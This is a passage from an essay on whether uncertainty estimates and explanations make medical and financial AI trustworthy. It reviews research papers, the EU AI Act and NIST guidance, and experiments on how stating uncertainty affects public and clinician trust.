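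Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, expect combining the two to "foster trust and pave the way for a broader adoption" in healthcare. They support this with two demonstrations. In the first, they added simulated noise to heart recordings and measured how consistently a heatmap highlighted the same parts. When the noise imitated a patient's movement, the consistency score averaged 0.85 for recordings the model classified correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong. In the second, they used Monte Carlo dropout to make 20 heatmaps for each of 394 brain scans. The average correlation between these and the ordinary heatmap was 0.76 when the prediction was right and 0.54 when it was wrong.

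An unstable heatmap can therefore warn of a wrong prediction. But no doctors took part, so the demonstrations aren't evidence about trust or adoption. Salvi and colleagues also give no figures for how well the model's ordinary confidence would have identified the same errors.

A heatmap can also be consistent when the model is relying on an irrelevant feature. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reliably locate the same features and still misinterpret them. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion classifier learned to associate cancer with the rulers that appeared in many training images of malignant lesions.

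Other papers aim to influence users' attitudes. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* describes both fields as "aiming to achieve user trust", and Zhu and colleagues hope that combining them will make explanations more acceptable to users. But the experiments in both papers measured properties of the explanations, not users' reactions to them.

### What official frameworks ask for

Salvi and colleagues also write that the combination complies with new legal standards for AI in healthcare, but they don't name any. The best-known European and US texts cover error rates and explanations separately, and they don't require an uncertainty estimate with every output.

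An expert group set up by the European Commission published the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in 2019. According to *Trustworthy AI*, a paper on how to respond to AI errors, these guidelines probably did the most to popularise the term "trustworthy AI". They are voluntary and contain seven requirements. Under "technical robustness and safety", they ask that a system be able to indicate how likely errors are when it can't avoid them. Explainability comes under another requirement, transparency. The passage on errors comes close to asking for uncertainty estimates, but a hospital could arguably satisfy it by reporting that the classifier gives the wrong result for 5% of women.

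NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary. It lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. It asks organisations to include measures of uncertainty in their performance tests. A test on about 1,800 scans might show an error rate of 5%, give or take 1 point. That margin applies to the classifier's average performance and doesn't show how uncertain one woman's diagnosis is. NIST's earlier knowledge-limits principle goes further by asking that a system answer only when its confidence is high enough.

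The EU AI Act is binding. Its Articles 13 to 15 cover "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions that state the expected accuracy, what could affect it and, where applicable, how the system can help to explain its output |
| 14, human oversight | People who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it |
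| 15, accuracy and robustness | An appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions |

None of these articles explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each output. Article 14 arguably implies such a requirement in some cases, because a radiologist can hardly interpret "cancer" correctly without knowing whether the classifier gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. But a provider might reply that user training and a clear statement of the system's limits are enough.

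Article 86 of the Act does give some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. It covers a list of uses, including credit scoring, so the loan applicant with the 27% risk of default could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list does not include diagnostic devices, so the woman with the scan would need to rely on other laws.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should check which timetable is in force.

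### Is a good record enough?

The frameworks ask for both reliability and explanations, but some philosophers think that reliability alone can justify believing what a system reports. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medical AI. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) calls the theory "externalist" in its subtitle, meaning that facts outside a person's awareness can justify a belief.

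Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Suppose two such systems have each got their last 20 doses right, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. Only the first system's success is a good reason to expect the next dose to be right. The record alone may not distinguish them, since a system that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row. Durán and Formanek therefore describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

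- Verification and validation, in which developers compare results with known solutions and with real measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods.
- The judgement of experts.

Explanations are not on this list. Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second program, such as one that draws heatmaps. Doctors can't follow that program either, so they need a reason to believe it, and using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

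This argument shows that an attractive heatmap is not enough, but it doesn't rule out explanations as evidence. By the reliabilists' own standard, a doctor could believe an explanation method without seeing inside it if it had a good record of, for instance, predicting what happens when someone covers the part of the scan it highlights. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, because they add transparency as a further sign of reliability. They even call it "necessary". In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find this hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

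Véliz and colleagues grant that a reliable system may justify a belief, but they worry mainly about what patients and doctors can do with its output. Suppose an opaque system recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and the patient can't question that judgement if she can't see it.

Durán and Jongsma agree that believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The algorithm's reliability can't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors and patients have to deliberate, but think they can do so without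 seeing inside the algorithm.

### What uncertainty estimates add to the dispute

Uncertainty estimates help reliabilists be more specific about what is reliable. Suppose the breast-cancer classifier is right about 95% of all women, 80% of those whose results it reports with 80% confidence, and 60% of the women under 40 in that group. All three figures describe the process that produced the 32-year-old's result, and reliabilists need to say which one matters. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reporting confidence separates the easy cases from the hard ones, so the doctor doesn't have to apply the 95% to everybody, but it doesn't settle whether to use the 80% or the 60% for this patient.

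An uncertainty estimate also needs its own evidence of reliability. Comparing it with later diagnoses is a form of validation, so reliabilists can count calibrated confidence as a reason to trust a system, but not confidence that nobody has checked.

For the critics, uncertainty estimates can help separate facts from values. Instead of recommending chemotherapy, a system could report a 70% chance of surviving five years with it and 62% without it, along with the risk of serious side effects. The patient could then decide whether the 8-percentage-point improvement was worth the treatment. She should also know if the benefit might be anywhere between 1 and 15 points. She could then challenge a recommendation that didn't reflect what she wanted, although she still couldn't challenge the 70% itself.

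Improper or outdated reasons are harder to deal with. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, the algorithm rightly rates the cancer as serious if the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep doing this and lead to unnecessary operations. An uncertainty estimate might not reveal the problem, because it could stay low for these patients. An explanation that listed the patient's postcode would give a doctor a reason to ask about the factory.

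Checking the algorithm against hospital records might not reveal the mistake either. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have done any harm, nobody finds out that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could expose such overtreatment. That may be too strong, since a hospital might notice that it was diagnosing serious cancer more often in one area without seeing more deaths among untreated patients there. But calibration wouldn't solve the problem if the calibration data contained the same mistaken judgements.

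Véliz and colleagues also suggest that transparency might protect doctors from relying too much on algorithms. The experiments on explanations offer little support for this, because giving people reasons often led them to agree with wrong answers as well as right ones. The better argument for giving reasons is that they let someone object to a particular decision.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

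Developers may hesitate to show uncertainty for fear that users will trust the system less. The best evidence comes from research on public statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read one of three statistics, such as UK unemployment of 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others saw no range but were told that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

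Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used the statistic that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The averages for the 12 countries come from the researchers' statistical model.

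| | No uncertainty | Range | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (1,122 people): trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| First experiment: trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| 12 countries (10,519 people): trust in the number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| 12 countries: trust in the source | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |

Giving a range with a number slightly lowered trust in the number, though the drop was statistically significant only in the larger study. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Describing the uncertainty in vague words lowered trust in the number more than a range did. On the BBC website, readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" recognised that the figure was less certain but trusted it about as much as other readers did.

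These averages hide differences between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more educated groups generally wanted patients to see the interval.

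Kerr and colleagues caution that very wide ranges may be an exception to the reassuring results, but the evidence is mixed. In their second study, a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" made no significant difference to trust in the number, but adding "±99,000" lowered it, although the two mean the same. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Kreps and Kriner in which ranges reduced trust in science.

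Readers of a news story tolerate wide ranges, perhaps because they don't usually have to act on the number. The doctors in Bhatt and colleagues' example, who did have to act, gave up on a tool whose intervals were too wide to use.

The width of a range also has worryingly little effect on how uncertain people think a number is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the original unemployment range, or changed the wording to match, people rated the number as about equally uncertain. But a number with a wide range deserves less trust than one with a narrow range. If radiologists responded similarly, seeing an interval would remind them that the classifier can be wrong but wouldn't help them recognize when it probably is.

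### What is known about trust in AI

Evidence about AI is more limited. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from September 2026, included only three papers on how an AI's expressed confidence affects trust, with an average of 151 participants. Public statistics are also an imperfect guide to AI, because a person who works with an AI sees a new estimate with every case and often learns whether the AI was right.

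Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, tracked how pharmacists' trust in an AI changed as they used it. Thirty US pharmacists checked whether pills in 100 bottles matched a reference picture, with advice from an AI that was right 82% of the time. Half also saw a chart of 50 probabilities the AI had calculated for its identification of the pill. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

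Pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more at the end of the task, but their average trust over the whole task was not significantly higher. Even the result for final trust is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.04 matches a test for a difference in one direction only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.07.

The changes in trust from bottle to bottle are more informative. With the chart, trust rose more when the AI approved a correct drug and fell more when it approved a wrong one. Both responses are desirable, although the AI approved a wrong drug in only two of the 100 trials. But when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose, as it should, among pharmacists without the chart and fell among those with it.

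A randomised trial from November 2026, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, had more encouraging results for patients having surgery. One group received structured communication that acknowledged that information from AI may be general or uncertain, and explained who was professionally responsible and how clinicians would interpret the information for each patient. These patients trusted the clinical team more than patients who received general supportive communication. The trial measured trust in the team, not the AI, and can't show which element made the difference. It does suggest that admitting uncertainty need not reduce trust when patients also know who is responsible for their care.

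### Earning trust and deserving it

A developer could print "±2 points" beside every prediction without calculating anything. Going by the surveys, this would probably reduce users' trust very little, and they might trust the system as much as one with carefully tested intervals. Kerr and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, but even they measured how trustworthy people thought the numbers were, which is still an attitude. Finding out whether the intervals deserve trust requires comparing them with actual outcomes. The comparison has to include the people a provider might want to mislead, as the case of the lender that faked doubt about certain applicants shows.

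Leaving out uncertainty can also lead people to trust a result more than they should. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of how three countries worded COVID-19 test results. Early UK wording did not mention that a test could be wrong, while New Zealand's was more explicit about this. People who read the UK wording were more likely to put the chance of infection at exactly 0% or 100%. They were also the most likely to say that someone with symptoms and a negative test definitely did not need to isolate. The UK wording might still have scored better in a survey that measured only trust.

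Schneider and colleagues distinguish communication meant to persuade from communication meant to inform. By that distinction, a hospital that shows uncertainty to make patients trust its classifier is trying to persuade them. If it wants to inform them, it should test whether they understand the risk well enough to make a decision, and accept that some may then trust the classifier less.

Even accurate and well-understood uncertainty estimates would cover only part of trustworthiness. Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025) make this point about using AI to find new materials in *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*. They propose seven principles: generalizability, interpretability, fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and stability. Uncertainty estimates can support some of these; for example, the spread of an ensemble's predictions may indicate how stable a modelling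 approach is. But by transparency they mean access to the data, the code and the model, which no uncertainty estimate provides. They conclude that uncertainty quantification informs a framework for trustworthy AI but "cannot substitute" for one.

Their review of 63 papers supports this. The median paper addressed five of the seven principles. About half of the papers (31) used Bayesian methods, which inherently produce uncertainty estimates, but only five of these directly discussed fairness, which here includes bias against whole classes of materials. The scoring is rough because each paper got a 0 or 1 for each principle, based on what its authors seemed to intend. The review is also inconsistent about whether the other papers most often neglected interpretability or stability. A paper with a full score would have addressed all seven principles, but its model could still be untrustworthy.

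Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be trustworthy at all. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley argues that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because trusting someone places moral obligations on that person. Mainz disputes this argument in *Medical AI*. If Hatherley is right, better uncertainty estimates can make a classifier more reliable to use, but only the hospital and the developers can be trustworthy.

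Under both views, the hospital still has duties that an uncertainty estimate can't fulfil. *Trustworthy AI* argues that a proper response to AI errors must include compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier estimates that 1,000 women each have a 0.5% risk of cancer. The hospital doesn't call them back because its threshold is about 1%, but about five of them have cancer. The estimate was right and the rule was sensible, so a scheme that required proof of fault might pay these women nothing. The hospital could use the 0.5% to work out how much money to set aside for compensation, but it would still have to decide to pay it.
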